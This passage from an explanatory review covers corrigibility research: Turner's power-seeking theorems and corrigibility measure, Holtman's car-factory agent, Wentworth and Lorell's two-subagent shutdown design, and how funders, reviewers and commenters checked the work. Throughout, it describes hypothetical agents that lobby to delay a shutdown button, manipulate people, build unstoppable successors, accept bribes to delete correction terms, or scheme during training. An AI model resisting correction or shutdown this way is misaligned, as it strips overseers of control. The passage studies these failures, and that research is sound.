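Attainable utility preservation partly escapes the problem because its penalty depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing, which in turn depends on what people want. The agent loses points for avoiding correction whether people were going to send it to A or to C. Turner did not consider this a solution because it works only in a narrow range of cases, such as when people are about to shut the agent down. In 2023 he added a note calling the post correct in its narrow claims but irrelevant to alignment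 in practice.

### How much can a person still change?

In 2021 Turner also published a way to measure corrigibility by degree, which he had worked out in 2020. *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* describes a game in which a person and an AI act at the same time, and some of the person's actions rewrite the AI's policy. The measure is

Corrigibility = max *I*( π_human at time *t* ; π_AI at time *n* )

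Here *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies that the person could think of, and *n* is later than *t*. Suppose a person can leave the AI's policy as it is or replace it with one of three others. Knowing what the person chooses then reveals which of four policies the AI will follow, so the measure is 2 bits. If the AI first disables the terminal that people use to reprogram it, it follows the same policy whatever the person does, and the measure is 0. An AI that copies a person's movements also scores 0 if its policy of copying never changes.

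Turner used the example of a room with blue walls to separate persuasion from manipulation. The AI can argue for a colour, and the person can ignore the argument. It can also manipulate the person, which has a fixed chance of settling the colour whatever the person wanted. Only manipulation lowers the score. One commenter pointed out that this works because Turner wrote manipulation into the rules of the game. In reality someone would have to define it, and an agent could use any method the definition left out.

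The measure also counts control that nobody would want. In Turner's own example, an AI scores high even though it kills a person just before adopting the policy that person had asked for. An AI that always adopts the opposite of what people request can score high too. In comments on *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, the pseudonymous tailcalled added the example of an AI that does whatever people ask as long as they first enter its torture chamber. Another commenter imagined 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. Turner's measure gives a free choice among the bad policies about 166 bits and a free choice among the good ones about 100, so an AI that offers only bad policies counts as more corrigible. The commenter suggested weighting the changes by how much people care about them. Turner replied that he was measuring one aspect of corrigibility, not proposing a solution. He had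 already warned in the post that it would be unsafe to have a capable AI maximise the measure.

### Holtman's car factory

Turner's proof doesn't cover reward functions like that of Holtman's 2019 agent, whose reward changes when someone presses the button. Holtman wanted a safety layer that a designer could add to any utility-maximising agent, however capable. His example is an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars in each step. A petrol car earns 2 points until people decide they want no more of them and press the button, and loses 2 points after that. An electric car always earns 1 point. People will press the button at the end of the sixth step unless the agent gives up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or later press.

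The simulated agent can predict its world perfectly. It switches to electric cars when people press the button, as it should, but it uses any lobbying power it has to delay the press, and with enough power it delays the press for the factory's whole life. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 removes the incentive to delay, but at 2.5 the agent lobbies for an earlier press. The designer would have to set this reward correctly before starting the agent, because if people chose it later, the agent would lobby them about that too.

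Holtman credits Stuart Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the balancing payment itself at the moment of the press. In Holtman's version the agent receives, once,

*f* = *V*(normal rewards) − *V*(rewards after the press)

where each *V* is the total discounted reward the agent could expect from then on if it acted on those rewards. With Holtman's discount factor of 0.9 and 19 steps left, ten petrol cars per step would have been worth 173 points, and ten electric cars per step are worth 86.5. The payment is therefore 86.5, and the agent ends up with 173 points whether or not anyone presses the button. Lobbying would cost it a car and gain it nothing. In the simulations the corrected agent never lobbied, even when one lobbying action could move the press by five steps.

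In the 2015 model, the agent's utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman put the reward function inside the world, where the agent or anyone else can rewrite it. An agent that judges what its successors would do by its current reward function has a reason to keep that function intact. Holtman argues that this includes the part that governs what the agent does after a button press, as long as there is some chance of a press. He claims to prove that his full design, which adds a second correction term, meets all five conditions in a large set of "non-hostile" universes.

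Holtman illustrates the restriction with two animals. The Unstoppable Weasel chews through the agent's wiring whatever the agent does, so no agent in its universe can be corrigible. The Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then went back to lobbying. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refused until the Cat offered 5,006 cars. But a penalty that large might lead the agent to put a lot of resources into guarding against meteorites, or to pay off anyone who threatens to alter its reward function, even if the threat is not very credible.

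The agent also leaves the button alone only if pressing or disabling it lowers production. When either action cut production by 1% for one step, the agent did neither. When production stayed the same, the agent was indifferent, and when production rose by 1%, it pressed or disabled the button. Holtman thinks designers can usually ensure a loss by making the button physically hard to reach. That may work for a physical button, but it is less clear that it would work when the "button" is a decision by people the agent can talk to.

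Indifference may also have a deeper problem. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown while also betting sensibly when its choice does not affect how likely the event is. For a rough example, an agent might be offered a bonus that it gets only if it stays on. A sensible agent accepts, since accepting does not change the chance of shutdown, but it then has something to lose from being shut down.

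### Would the factory build an unstoppable machine?

In 2024, John Wentworth criticized Holtman's construction in the comments under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a post he had written with David Lorell. After about an hour with Holtman's paper, he concluded that the construction basically does not work. He argued that until someone presses the button, the agent behaves as if it will continue its normal work forever, because the compensating reward cancels everything that depends on the rewards after the press. The agent therefore has no reason to build successors that people can stop. Wentworth suspected a mistake in the proof but had not found it.

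A commenter who had studied the paper more closely replied that in Holtman's simulator the agent does not choose to build such successors. The commenter said that the basic agent is indifferent between successors that people can stop and successors that they cannot, but that a fuller version is corrigible. The commenter also offered to code up any counterexample. Wentworth proposed one in which the agent must build one of two machines at the start and has no choices after that. One machine makes a petrol car at every step forever. The other makes petrol cars until people press the button, then electric ones.

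Under Holtman's definitions, with 19 steps left when people press the button, the basic agent values the two machines like this:

| Machine | Reward after the press | Payment at the press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | −17.3 | 17.3 − (−17.3) = 34.6 | 17.3 |
| Obeys the button | 8.6 | 8.6 − 8.6 = 0 | 8.6 |

The basic agent therefore prefers the machine that ignores the button, as Wentworth said. The first correction term is meant to compensate the agent for the button press, but here it also compensates for the damage the machine does afterwards. An agent that kept running and could replace the obedient machine with few resources would be close to indifferent, which may explain the commenter's claim. The calculation leaves out Holtman's second correction term, so it does not refute his theorem about the full design, but it shows that the first term alone fails the same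 condition the 2015 designs failed.

Wentworth also complained that Holtman kept patching individual failures, and that Holtman's many time steps made mistakes harder to see than in the 2015 paper. The commenter found the proofs intuitive and thought it was hubristic to start the field over as if nobody had made progress since 2015, but agreed that patches adding a constant penalty are unsatisfying.

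### Planning in a world that isn't real

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) turns the idea behind the payment into a general design method. The agent uses machine learning to build a model of a world designed to differ from the real one, works out the best action in that imaginary world, and takes the same action in reality. In the car factory, for example, the imaginary world might be one in which nobody presses the button. Lobbying would achieve nothing there, so the agent would not lobby in reality.

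Holtman uses the method to construct an emergency stop button and an interlock that stops the agent before an "intelligence explosion", in which it rapidly improves itself. He also constructs a terminal through which people can keep improving the agent's reward function while the method suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate them.

The designer must specify exactly how the imaginary world differs from the real one, and the agent must actually plan in the imaginary one. If an advanced system learns its own model of the world, someone has to find the button in that model before changing anything about it. The method also makes the agent worse at preparing for what will actually happen. A factory that plans as if nobody will ever press the button might sign a ten-year contract for petrol engines the day before someone presses it. Wentworth's worry about successors also seems to apply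 here, unless the designer adds a safeguard.

### Two subagents and one button

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) also make their agent plan for worlds that aren't real, but they use two. They aimed only to get past the barriers in the 2015 work on a toy problem in which the agent acts once, people press the button or don't, and the agent acts again.

The AI contains two subagents, one that wants to do the normal work and one that wants to shut down. Either can veto an action, in which case the AI takes a default action. The working subagent plans as if something outside the world will leave the shutdown button unpressed, and the shutdown subagent plans as if something outside the world will press it. In causal inference, these assumptions are written do(unpressed) and do(pressed), where "do" means setting a variable without changing its causes.

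Wentworth and Lorell argue that the subagents will then bet all their influence on the button. Each is certain of winning, so the working subagent promises the other full control if someone presses the button, and the shutdown subagent makes the reverse promise. Before the press, any action has to be at least as good as the default for both of them. The shutdown subagent would usually veto building a helper that pursues the normal work forever, so the AI won't build one. Since neither subagent believes anything in the world affects the button, neither has a reason to tamper with it. Wentworth and Lorell were least sure of this last claim.

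One commenter tried to construct a counterexample to the two-subagent design using a lottery. Suppose three cases are equally likely: people press the button, people don't press it, or the AI wins the lottery and controls the button. Both subagents score 0 in the first two cases. In the third, the working subagent scores 6 and the shutdown subagent scores −6. The working subagent averages only over cases where the button is unpressed, and the shutdown subagent only over cases where it is pressed. If the AI plans to press the button when it wins, the working subagent expects 0 and the shutdown subagent expects −3. If the AI plans not to press it, they expect 3 and 0. Both do better with the second plan, so they agree to manipulate the button.

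Wentworth answered that the commenter had used ordinary conditional probability, which keeps only the cases where the button is in a given position. The do-operator keeps all three cases and sets the button's position in each. The working subagent then expects 2 and the shutdown subagent −2, whatever the AI plans. The commenter accepted this.

Other objections were harder to answer. The commenter jessicata pointed out that the AI will bet that the button has nothing to do with the person pressing it, so anyone who knows better can win money by betting against it. Wentworth suggested adding a third subagent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about winning internal bets, but he could not say whether it would bring back the incentive to influence the button. Another commenter thought it might be hard to keep subagents so mistaken, and Wentworth agreed. That commenter also suggested that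 the shutdown subagent would veto any investment that costs 1 now and earns 10 at every later step, because it expects to be off before the returns arrive. Wentworth answered that the shutdown subagent has its own utility function, which need not count those costs.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged several gaps in their proposal. If the default action is to do nothing, the shutdown subagent may be satisfied with that and veto everything else. The AI also has no reason to keep the button working or its operators alive, so it would be indifferent to killing them as a side effect. A commenter added that the subagents might try to kill each other to remove the veto.

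By then Wentworth had changed his mind about subagents and thought that a group of them tends to merge into a single expected-utility maximiser. He suggested that the probability the merged agent gave to the button being pressed would mostly reflect the subagents' bargaining power rather than the evidence. He said a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley had led him to think of subagents as a tool for corrigibility, but that he had never understood it well enough to compare it with his own. Thornley's agents would have no preference between being shut down earlier or later, so they do not fit the assumption that a rational agent ranks every pair of outcomes.

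Several commenters preferred an AI that is uncertain about what people want and treats a button press as information. The known difficulty is that such an agent loses its reason to defer once it has learned enough not to need the information. Wentworth had held a similar view for some years, but changed his mind because people value being able to correct their machines, so corrigibility is one of the human values the AI would have to learn. If some kinds of utility maximiser cannot represent corrigibility, they cannot fully represent human values either.

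### What later papers took up

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability. They prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, keeps people in control and avoids harm to the user. They also analyse Turner's concept of non-obstruction, three earlier algorithms for human control and a new one. In the comments on the 2024 proposal, one of the two noted that it resembled their own work and an earlier form of indifference by Jessica Taylor.

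The 2015 conditions have stayed in use longer than any of the constructions meant to satisfy them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines corrigibility by the same five conditions and treats it as a more attainable target than writing down all of human morality. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to build on Wentworth and Lorell's subagents or on Turner's measure.

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes the recent method closest to Holtman's compensating reward. The agent predicts how much reward it would earn if it could prevent an update to its goal without sacrificing any reward, and it receives that amount when it accepts the update. If the workshop robot expected 0.66 for fetching the parcel without interference, it would get 0.66 for letting its supervisor change its goal, so it would gain nothing by resisting. Holtman's agent calculates its compensating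 reward from a perfect model of the world, whereas this agent learns to predict the amount. A modified version extends corrigibility to any new agents that the agent creates. Wentworth thought Holtman had failed to meet this condition.

According to the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, the existing literature does not specify goals that are both corrigible and competitive with alternatives. That is hard to reconcile with Holtman's 2019 claim to have added corrigibility to arbitrary utility maximisers. The evidence that agents can learn the new goals comes from two gridworld experiments, so it is about as limited as Turner's evidence for AUP was in 2019.

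## How was the work checked?

Much of the checking in this field happened in comment threads. For example, Wentworth disputed Holtman's corrigibility proofs in one, and someone who had studied the proofs for longer disagreed with Wentworth. Funders, conference reviewers, newsletter writers, LessWrong's voters and a few philosophers also judged parts of the work, but only some of them looked at proofs.

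### What the funders found out

The researchers Habryka consulted could read everything Turner had posted. Their praise is fair evidence that his ideas were useful to people in the field, which is most of what a grantmaker needs to know, but poor evidence that his theorems were right. Habryka does not discuss any theorems in his write-ups or mention that a referee had checked one.

The grant for work on power-seeking dates from January 2020, weeks after the first version of the paper appeared. In the second version, Turner and colleagues claimed that a theorem showed far-sighted optimal agents would usually acquire resources. By June 2021 they had downgraded this claim to a conjecture.

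Fund managers sometimes read the research. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, Daniel Eth explains a third grant, of $80,401, to Tegan McCaslin, who worked independently on AI forecasting. He had read her report comparing primate and bird brains and skimmed a draft comparing biological evolution with deep learning. He thought the evidence largely supported her conclusions, but that both projects had too few data points to support strong conclusions.

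Eth also described the risks of long-term independent research in his write-up. He thought the biggest was that researchers lose touch with what their field needs and produce almost nothing of value. He also worried that they get little feedback on particular projects and on their skills, and that their work attracts less attention than equally good work from an organisation whose staff pass it around. He saw no sign that McCaslin was losing touch, and she had shown drafts to senior researchers. But he thought too few people knew about her work, and he advised her to post more of it before it was finished.

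Habryka relied on public posting too. He wrote that he probably would not have funded Manheim without Manheim's record of arguing in public, and that he would hesitate to fund him again if Manheim stopped. In effect, the fund left some of the checking to forum readers.

### Two people, two versions of the paper

Turner already did what Eth recommended, so his work is a good test of how well public comment catches errors. The most persistent critic of the power-seeking theorems was a commenter, Ofer, who by June 2021 had spent more than 40 hours reading, discussing and thinking about the paper and its earlier versions.

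In one of their first exchanges, Ofer was working from the version on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. According to its abstract, the paper gave sufficient conditions for optimal policies to seek power, given "a class of neutral reward function distributions". That abstract still appears in *TASP Ep 3 Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a podcast announcement. Ofer could not find where the paper described the conditions. Turner apologised and explained that he had been talking about a much broader version that was not yet public, which he had mentioned only in passing. He felt bad because Ofer had read the old version so carefully. He shared the draft with Ofer, offered it to anyone else who asked, and updated the public version soon afterwards.

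Ofer had still found a real problem in the old version, which said that actions that allow strictly more control over the future were always useful for most goals. Ofer described a small environment where, for most reward functions, the best policy immediately leaves the state with the most POWER. Turner agreed that the sentence was poorly worded.

Ofer's other argument was about how to count states. Suppose a robot chooses between two buttons at each of ten steps, and pressing the first button at the first step turns it off. Ordinarily, this always leads to the same shutdown state. But if a harmless log records which button the robot chooses, even when the choice no longer does anything, there are 512 possible final states after shutdown and 512 after staying on. With random rewards, a patient agent then does best by shutting down half the time, so the log has removed the tendency to avoid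 shutdown.

Turner accepted the arithmetic but thought the log was supernatural, since it goes on recording the choices of an agent that has been destroyed, and said people would rarely write a reward function that depends on such a log. Ofer answered that the agent could be shut in a box, where it can still act but cannot affect anything outside. He also pointed out that in a deterministic world that can run backwards, the present state usually contains a record of every past action, so the log may already exist. Turner called one of Ofer's examples interesting and said he did not want to spend more time on the discussion. Thorstad's Dreamland objection relies on the same weakness, that the count changes with how the modeller divides up the world.

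### Did the posts claim too much?

Turner and colleagues claimed in the new version's abstract that, in certain environments, most beliefs about an agent's reward function should lead people to expect optimal policies to seek power. When Turner wrote a post about the results, Ofer replied that he had counted about 19 non-trivial definitions in the paper and could find no simple description of the environments its main claim covered, or any explanation of why they mattered. He thought nobody should use the paper for outreach or cite it as a proof of a core argument about AI risk, even if a leading conference accepted it. An influential critic of AI safety arguments had already mistaken an earlier version for a formal statement of the whole instrumental convergence thesis, when in Ofer's view it dealt only with self-preservation.

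Turner disagreed with nearly all of this. He said Ofer was criticising the post for claims it did not make, and asked whether he had read its note of caution and the paper's limitations section. Ofer had read the note but could not find a limitations section, and Turner admitted he had meant a passage on future work. The paper's conclusion did include the caveats that real tasks are often only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that the results do not prove superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner thought his hedging was already more careful than that in most work he could recall.

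These caveats answer the charge that the paper claimed to prove a core argument about AI risk, but they don't specify which environments the theorems cover. Ofer gave an example that amounts to a car on a one-way street with five stopping places, the last of which is equivalent to shutdown. At each place, the car can stay or drive on.

If the rewards are random and the car is patient, staying at the first place forever is best only when that place has the highest reward, a one in five chance. So driving on is best for four fifths of reward functions, although it gives up POWER. Turner replied that staying out of the last place is also best for most reward functions, and this is true for four fifths of them too. Both men were right, because the abstract's phrase "seek power" could refer to either result.

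Turner then stated the condition that the street violates. The outcomes available after one action must match some of the outcomes available after the other, and the two sets must not overlap. These sets overlap on the street because a car that stays for now can still drive on later. He agreed that the paper had not stated this principle and needed to. He had concentrated on the choice between survival and death because it always meets the condition and space was limited.

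Ofer also disputed the paper's suggestion that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase because breaking it removes options. He pointed out that swapping "whole" and "broken" turns any reward function that favours keeping the vase into one that favours breaking it, and that many other reward functions favour neither outcome. Turner said he had put the claim badly and meant only that most agents will not break the vase immediately.

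In the simplest case, reward depends only on whether the vase is whole, and the agent prefers reward sooner. Leaving out ties, half of the reward functions then favour breaking the vase at once and half favour leaving it alone. In a larger room, some reward functions make it best to visit a particular spot while the vase is whole and break it afterwards, so more reward functions favour waiting than breaking it at once. Turner's narrower claim therefore holds, but it is very weak in the simplest case, where it holds only because the paper counts an even split as "most". The published paper uses the narrower wording.

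Ofer's strongest point was about the paper's claim that a corollary proved optimal policies tend to avoid dying immediately in Pac-Man. The proof has to match outcomes exactly, including their probabilities. Dying immediately leads to one particular ending with certainty, but if the ghosts move at random, no policy that survives can be certain of any particular ending, so the match is impossible. Most reward functions might still favour survival, but the theorem would not prove it. Ofer asked for an example of an environment with randomness at every step that the main claim covered, and Turner did not give one in that exchange.

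Turner's general defence was that he could use the theorems to reason about almost any new environment he thought of, and that they were starting to explain results such as those in SafeLife, though he admitted that SafeLife took "a bit of squinting". His own success with the theorems is weak evidence that a reader would know when to trust them. Adam Shimi, who liked the paper much more than Ofer did, agreed that it didn't formally state which environments it covered. He suggested environments where some action leads to more long-run behaviours than another action from the same state. He found this class intuitive and thought it covered many of the situations people worry about.

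The discussion nearly disappeared from the Alignment Forum when somebody removed Ofer's first comment without explanation. Ofer asked whoever had done it to say why. One of the people in the thread apologised, saying he thought he had moved the comment to the forum by accident and had tried to undo the move.

Ofer later summarised his objections on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader suggested that he might be talking past Turner, but added that he didn't really understand the mathematics himself. Few of the people who could comment were able to judge who was right. In the published abstract, Turner and colleagues no longer refer to beliefs or to what one should expect, and instead say that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power in the environments they consider.

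### What the conference reviewers asked for

Anonymous reviewers assessed both the SafeLife paper and the power-seeking paper for NeurIPS, which accepted them as spotlights. The SafeLife paper, by Turner and colleagues, had five reviewers, whose knowledge of the subject varied widely. One called the work ground-breaking, another had never seen the term AUP before, and a third complained that the paper merely applied an existing method to a new environment.

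The enthusiastic reviewer asked whether Turner and colleagues had tested the agents on new boards or on the training boards, and said that either was fine if the paper specified it. The published version specifies that they used the training boards. The reviewer who was new to AUP noticed that one chart showed almost no side effects at the default settings, while the main results showed considerably more at the same settings. This reviewer also thought it strange that a stronger penalty sometimes led to more side effects, and asked Turner and colleagues to check both results. The published paper still gives two different figures for the default settings. Now that the experiments have been rerun, the difference may be ordinary variation between runs rather than an error, but the higher figure is a good reason not to rely on the lower one.

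Only one reviewer described checking the proofs in detail. The first theorem appeared correct to this reviewer, who had not checked one of the lemmas behind it. In the proof of the second, the reviewer found a step that misapplied an earlier result but did not affect the conclusion. The proof of the third had too little detail for the reviewer to verify. The reviewer also noted that a penalty the paper called small could be as large as 20 in an unpredictable environment with a discount factor of 0.95, and warned that realistic environments may have no clear way of doing nothing. Filan later raised this second concern with Turner on his podcast.

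After discussing Turner and colleagues' paper, the reviewers agreed that the experiments were significant and novel but that the theory was unclear and added little. According to the meta-review, some suggested cutting the theory section to make room for more about the experiments and related work. The meta-reviewer encouraged Turner and colleagues to take this suggestion seriously and recommended acceptance.

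A LessWrong reader, commenting on the post about the paper by Turner and colleagues, asked whether penalising changes in the autoencoder's number would work as well as penalising changes in the agent's ability to raise it. None of the five reviewers had asked this. If it did work as well, the experiments would be much less informative about preserving the ability to achieve goals. The reader then doubted the idea, because small changes in SafeLife grow over time. It was still a good question, and a fairly small experiment could have answered it.

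### Did peer review remove the alignment content?

In the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report, Habryka complained that peer review had forced authors to remove their main contributions to alignment. He was explaining a $75,000 grant to CHAI for a research engineer, which he supported. He said he chose the example for its simplicity, and that his wider worry was that mainstream machine learning had left no room for the safety work he valued most.

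The SafeLife reviews partly fit Habryka's account. Reviewers wanted less theory and more detail about experiments, but they objected to the theory because they found it unclear. The reviewer who checked the proofs praised the paper for making progress on an important problem in AI safety. The power-seeking paper also kept its warning about agents that resist deactivation. These two papers show that a paper could get through NeurIPS with its concern about safety intact, but they share a lead author and cannot show that Habryka was wrong about other papers, especially since authors may cut such material before they submit.

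A DeepMind researcher who had also worked on impact measures gave the best argument for going through peer review. The researcher often referred colleagues, especially those in reinforcement learning, to the power-seeking paper to explain why different goals might lead agents to the same intermediate steps. For that audience, a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference than Omohundro's essay. Ofer had objected to this kind of use. Conference acceptance gave machine learning researchers a reason to take the idea seriously, but it did not make the theorems' conditions easier to understand.

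### Newsletters, the annual review and philosophers

Rohin Shah wrote much of the AI Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research and added opinions. Issue 105 covered an earlier post by Turner on the AUP experiments. A summary like this helps researchers decide what to read, and its writer can spot a weak argument, but newsletters aren't expected to rerun experiments. The newsletter could hardly be an outside check on the power-seeking paper, because Shah co-wrote that paper.

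LessWrong also runs an annual review in which users nominate posts from an earlier year, write about how well they have held up, and vote. The review of 2019 posts included Turner's *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. Voters could see the post, the paper and about a year of discussion, so they were better placed than the first commenters to judge whether the idea had proved useful. In May 2023 Turner added a note calling the post beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". If he was right, the review had recognised a post whose main problem was the one Eth feared most, that it had little to do with what the field needed.

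Philosophers examined the work later still, after the theorems were published, and did not need to find errors in the proofs. Thorstad accepted the mathematics and asked what else would have to be true for a tendency to keep options open to lead to catastrophe. The SafeLife paper's reviewers had no reason to ask that, and Ofer had mostly asked where the theorems applied. Thorstad's article appeared in 2026, five years after the NeurIPS paper, which was too late to improve that paper.

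### How separate were the checkers?

Many of the people who checked the work knew or worked with one another. Shah was a co-author and wrote the newsletter. Asya Bergal also wrote for the newsletter, and became a fund manager in 2020. Several of the people Turner and colleagues thanked for comments on the power-seeking paper were also involved in other ways. Shimi received his grant a few months before he defended the paper against Ofer, and Filan (2021) interviewed Turner about it. Habryka, who argued for Turner's grants, also led the team that ran LessWrong.

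Some of this is hard to avoid in a small field, where people who know a subject well enough to check it usually know each other. The fund had rules about who could vote on a grant. For an anonymous grant in 2021, it also asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI, who was outside the fund, for a second opinion, and he thought the grant looked "pretty solid". No such rules applied to the references Habryka collected, and because he did not name the people who gave them, readers cannot tell whether any of them had also helped Turner with his drafts.

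The NeurIPS reviewers were probably the most independent, and the one who knew least about AUP found the suspicious chart. Ofer found more problems than any of them, but he spent over 40 hours on one paper, which few reviewers could do. He also considered himself part of the alignment community, as did Richard Ngo, whose objection to studying optimal policies Turner later said he should have listened to.

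## Why did some of the researchers later reject their own work?

Alex Turner came to accept Richard Ngo's objection to studying optimal policies, among other criticisms. Between 2022 and 2024 Turner also called attainable utility preservation (AUP) pointless for aligning advanced AI, called his 2019 post on power-seeking practically irrelevant to alignment, and wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He never withdrew any of the theorems, but he stopped believing that they describe the agents developers train.

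### What Turner withdrew and what he kept

Turner made the earliest of these statements soon after defending his thesis, in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022). The post mostly covers mistakes he made during the last four years of his doctorate, and in it he wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. He gave no technical objection to either. He had become more pessimistic about AUP and several other approaches after coming across a new theory of alignment, but admitted that it had given him no specific argument against them. He was still proud of his papers. In 2019 he had felt that instrumental convergence ought to be provable, and now he had proofs. He still thought it was cool that AUP had made an agent cautious in SafeLife with a single learned goal.

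Turner gave a technical reason in *Reward is not the optimization target*, published on July 25, 2022. He argued that training uses reward only to adjust the agent, which need not then pursue reward at all, although textbooks usually describe reward as what an agent learns to maximise. If he was right, knowing what is optimal for most reward functions is much less useful for predicting what trained agents will do.

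In February 2023 he posted the 2022 paper on retargetability to LessWrong. He still liked its theorems and thought they were informative about systems that choose according to, say, how many diamonds or paperclips will result. But he had been reluctant to share the paper because he thought the usual worries about AI systems as "utility maximisers" were subtly misguided, and he expected it to encourage them. He thought the 2021 paper made the mistake about reward very strongly and the 2022 paper made it less, partly because he had edited the 2022 paper. He thought only the 2022 paper had a chance of applying to realistic agents, and he added disclaimers to the 2021 one.

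Three months later he added the note calling *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* technically correct but practically irrelevant. In it he also objected to the post's "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and said he expected the post to harm the intuitions of readers who had not absorbed his essay on reward.

In March 2024, by then working at Google DeepMind, he published an essay criticising several standard arguments that AI threatens human existence. One of them holds that training will probably produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. The reason given is that many more goals would lead a model to scheme than to behave well sincerely.

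Turner answered with a case where the same reasoning fails. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. Of the functions that give the right answer on all 992 examples, the share that also gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. By that count, the network should have memorised its examples and failed on the others, but it learned to add. Turner concluded that counting functions doesn't predict what training will find. A useful count would have to cover the settings of the network's parameters that produce each kind of behaviour, and nobody knows how to do that for the models in question.

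In a footnote, Turner called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited both of his power-seeking papers. The comparison isn't exact, because developers choose a reward function, while nobody directly chooses which function a network will learn. But David Thorstad illustrated the same weakness by shuffling a person's values, and the addition example also includes a real prediction that failed. Turner had been less harsh a year earlier, when he thought the 2022 paper might apply to realistic training.

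The essay's argument is narrower than its tone suggests. Turner said he was not arguing that alignment is easy, and he excluded systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously from his argument. He still worried about people giving such systems large projects, competitive pressure to automate decisions, and governments misusing AI.

In another retrospective on his website in October 2024, he wrote that he was happy and proud about the 281 theorems in his thesis. He also wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper, to stop it from misleading people into thinking optimal policies are useful for forecasting what training produces.

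He had become slightly less critical of AUP. He wrote that it had not yet mattered for advanced AI but might one day help to train language-model agents to check with their users before doing anything drastic, although telling them to check might be enough. He had lost interest in broken vases for a reason unrelated to reward. Around 2018 he had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, but developers instead built systems that learn from human language. He found it hard to imagine that a robot based on one of these systems would know its owner wanted a clean room and still smash a vase to save time, though it might break one by accident if it misjudged its own movements.

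### How reward changes an agent

Many methods for training a neural network by reward build on an algorithm called REINFORCE. The agent acts, receives a reward and updates its parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in the network:

θ ← θ + α × *R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α for the learning rate, *R* for the reward that followed the action, and π(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. The last factor is a gradient, which gives the direction to change the parameters to make the same action more likely. The reward sets the size of the step.

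Suppose the workshop robot's network has one parameter for going around the vase and one for going through it, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. Both start at 50%. The robot goes around, and the designer gives it a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, this update raises the chance that it goes around next time to 73%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 88%, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 50%. PPO, the algorithm from the SafeLife experiments, works similarly but scales the update by how much better the action turned out than expected, instead of by the reward.

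The robot is now more inclined to go around the vase, but the arithmetic doesn't require the network to represent the reward, let alone aim for it. Turner wrote that reward "chisels" habits into an agent. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose to get the reward without completing its task rather than complete the task without getting the reward. An example would be someone who prefers the brain's reward signal for eating pizza to the pizza itself.

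Turner's main example was an AI that learns to put trash in a can because a person presses a button whenever it does. The AI later works out that the button triggers its training updates. It could press the button itself, but its training has strengthened behaviour that involves trash, and it has never acted for the sake of the button. Turner thought a reflective AI would leave the button alone, since pressing it would change what the AI pursues, so less trash would get put away. He recommended keeping the button out of reach until the AI understands this, because an AI that pressed it by accident early on would become more likely to press it again.

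One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. He also pointed out that if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. These replies show that selecting for reward doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it, but they don't show what a particular training method will produce. Turner acknowledged that some people do strongly value reward for its own sake, and considered this the best evidence against him.

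He also rejected one of his own earlier arguments. When Ngo objected to optimal policies, Turner had defended them by pointing to algorithms, such as value iteration, that eventually converge on one. Value iteration keeps a table with a value for every state and passes high values back to neighbouring states until the numbers settle. If taking a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, value iteration would send the agent there to take it. Real agents can't explore like this, because one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner now wrote that the convergence theorems don't apply to realistic training "even a little".

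This weakens the practical case for the power-seeking theorems, which relied on trained agents pursuing their reward, though the proofs still hold. AUP is less affected, because a penalty can train an agent to be cautious even if the agent doesn't care about reward.

Turner still accepted instrumental convergence. His explanation of why the AI leaves the button alone depends on it, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps that goal. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had led to the essay, remarked that the AI would probably still want to control the button to prevent people from changing its values, which he called power-seeking, not reward-seeking. So an agent with no interest in reward could still resist correction, the problem Turner had set out to understand.

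### Do systems that plan pursue reward?

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the plan with the most expected reward and that no computer can run exactly. He thought AIXI had no practical relevance to alignment. The pseudonymous writer gwern argued that the exception covers many real algorithms, such as a program that plays a board game by tree search, looking ahead through possible moves and favouring the ones that lead to a win. Turner agreed that this kind of search optimises reward. In September 2023 he added a note explaining that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world.

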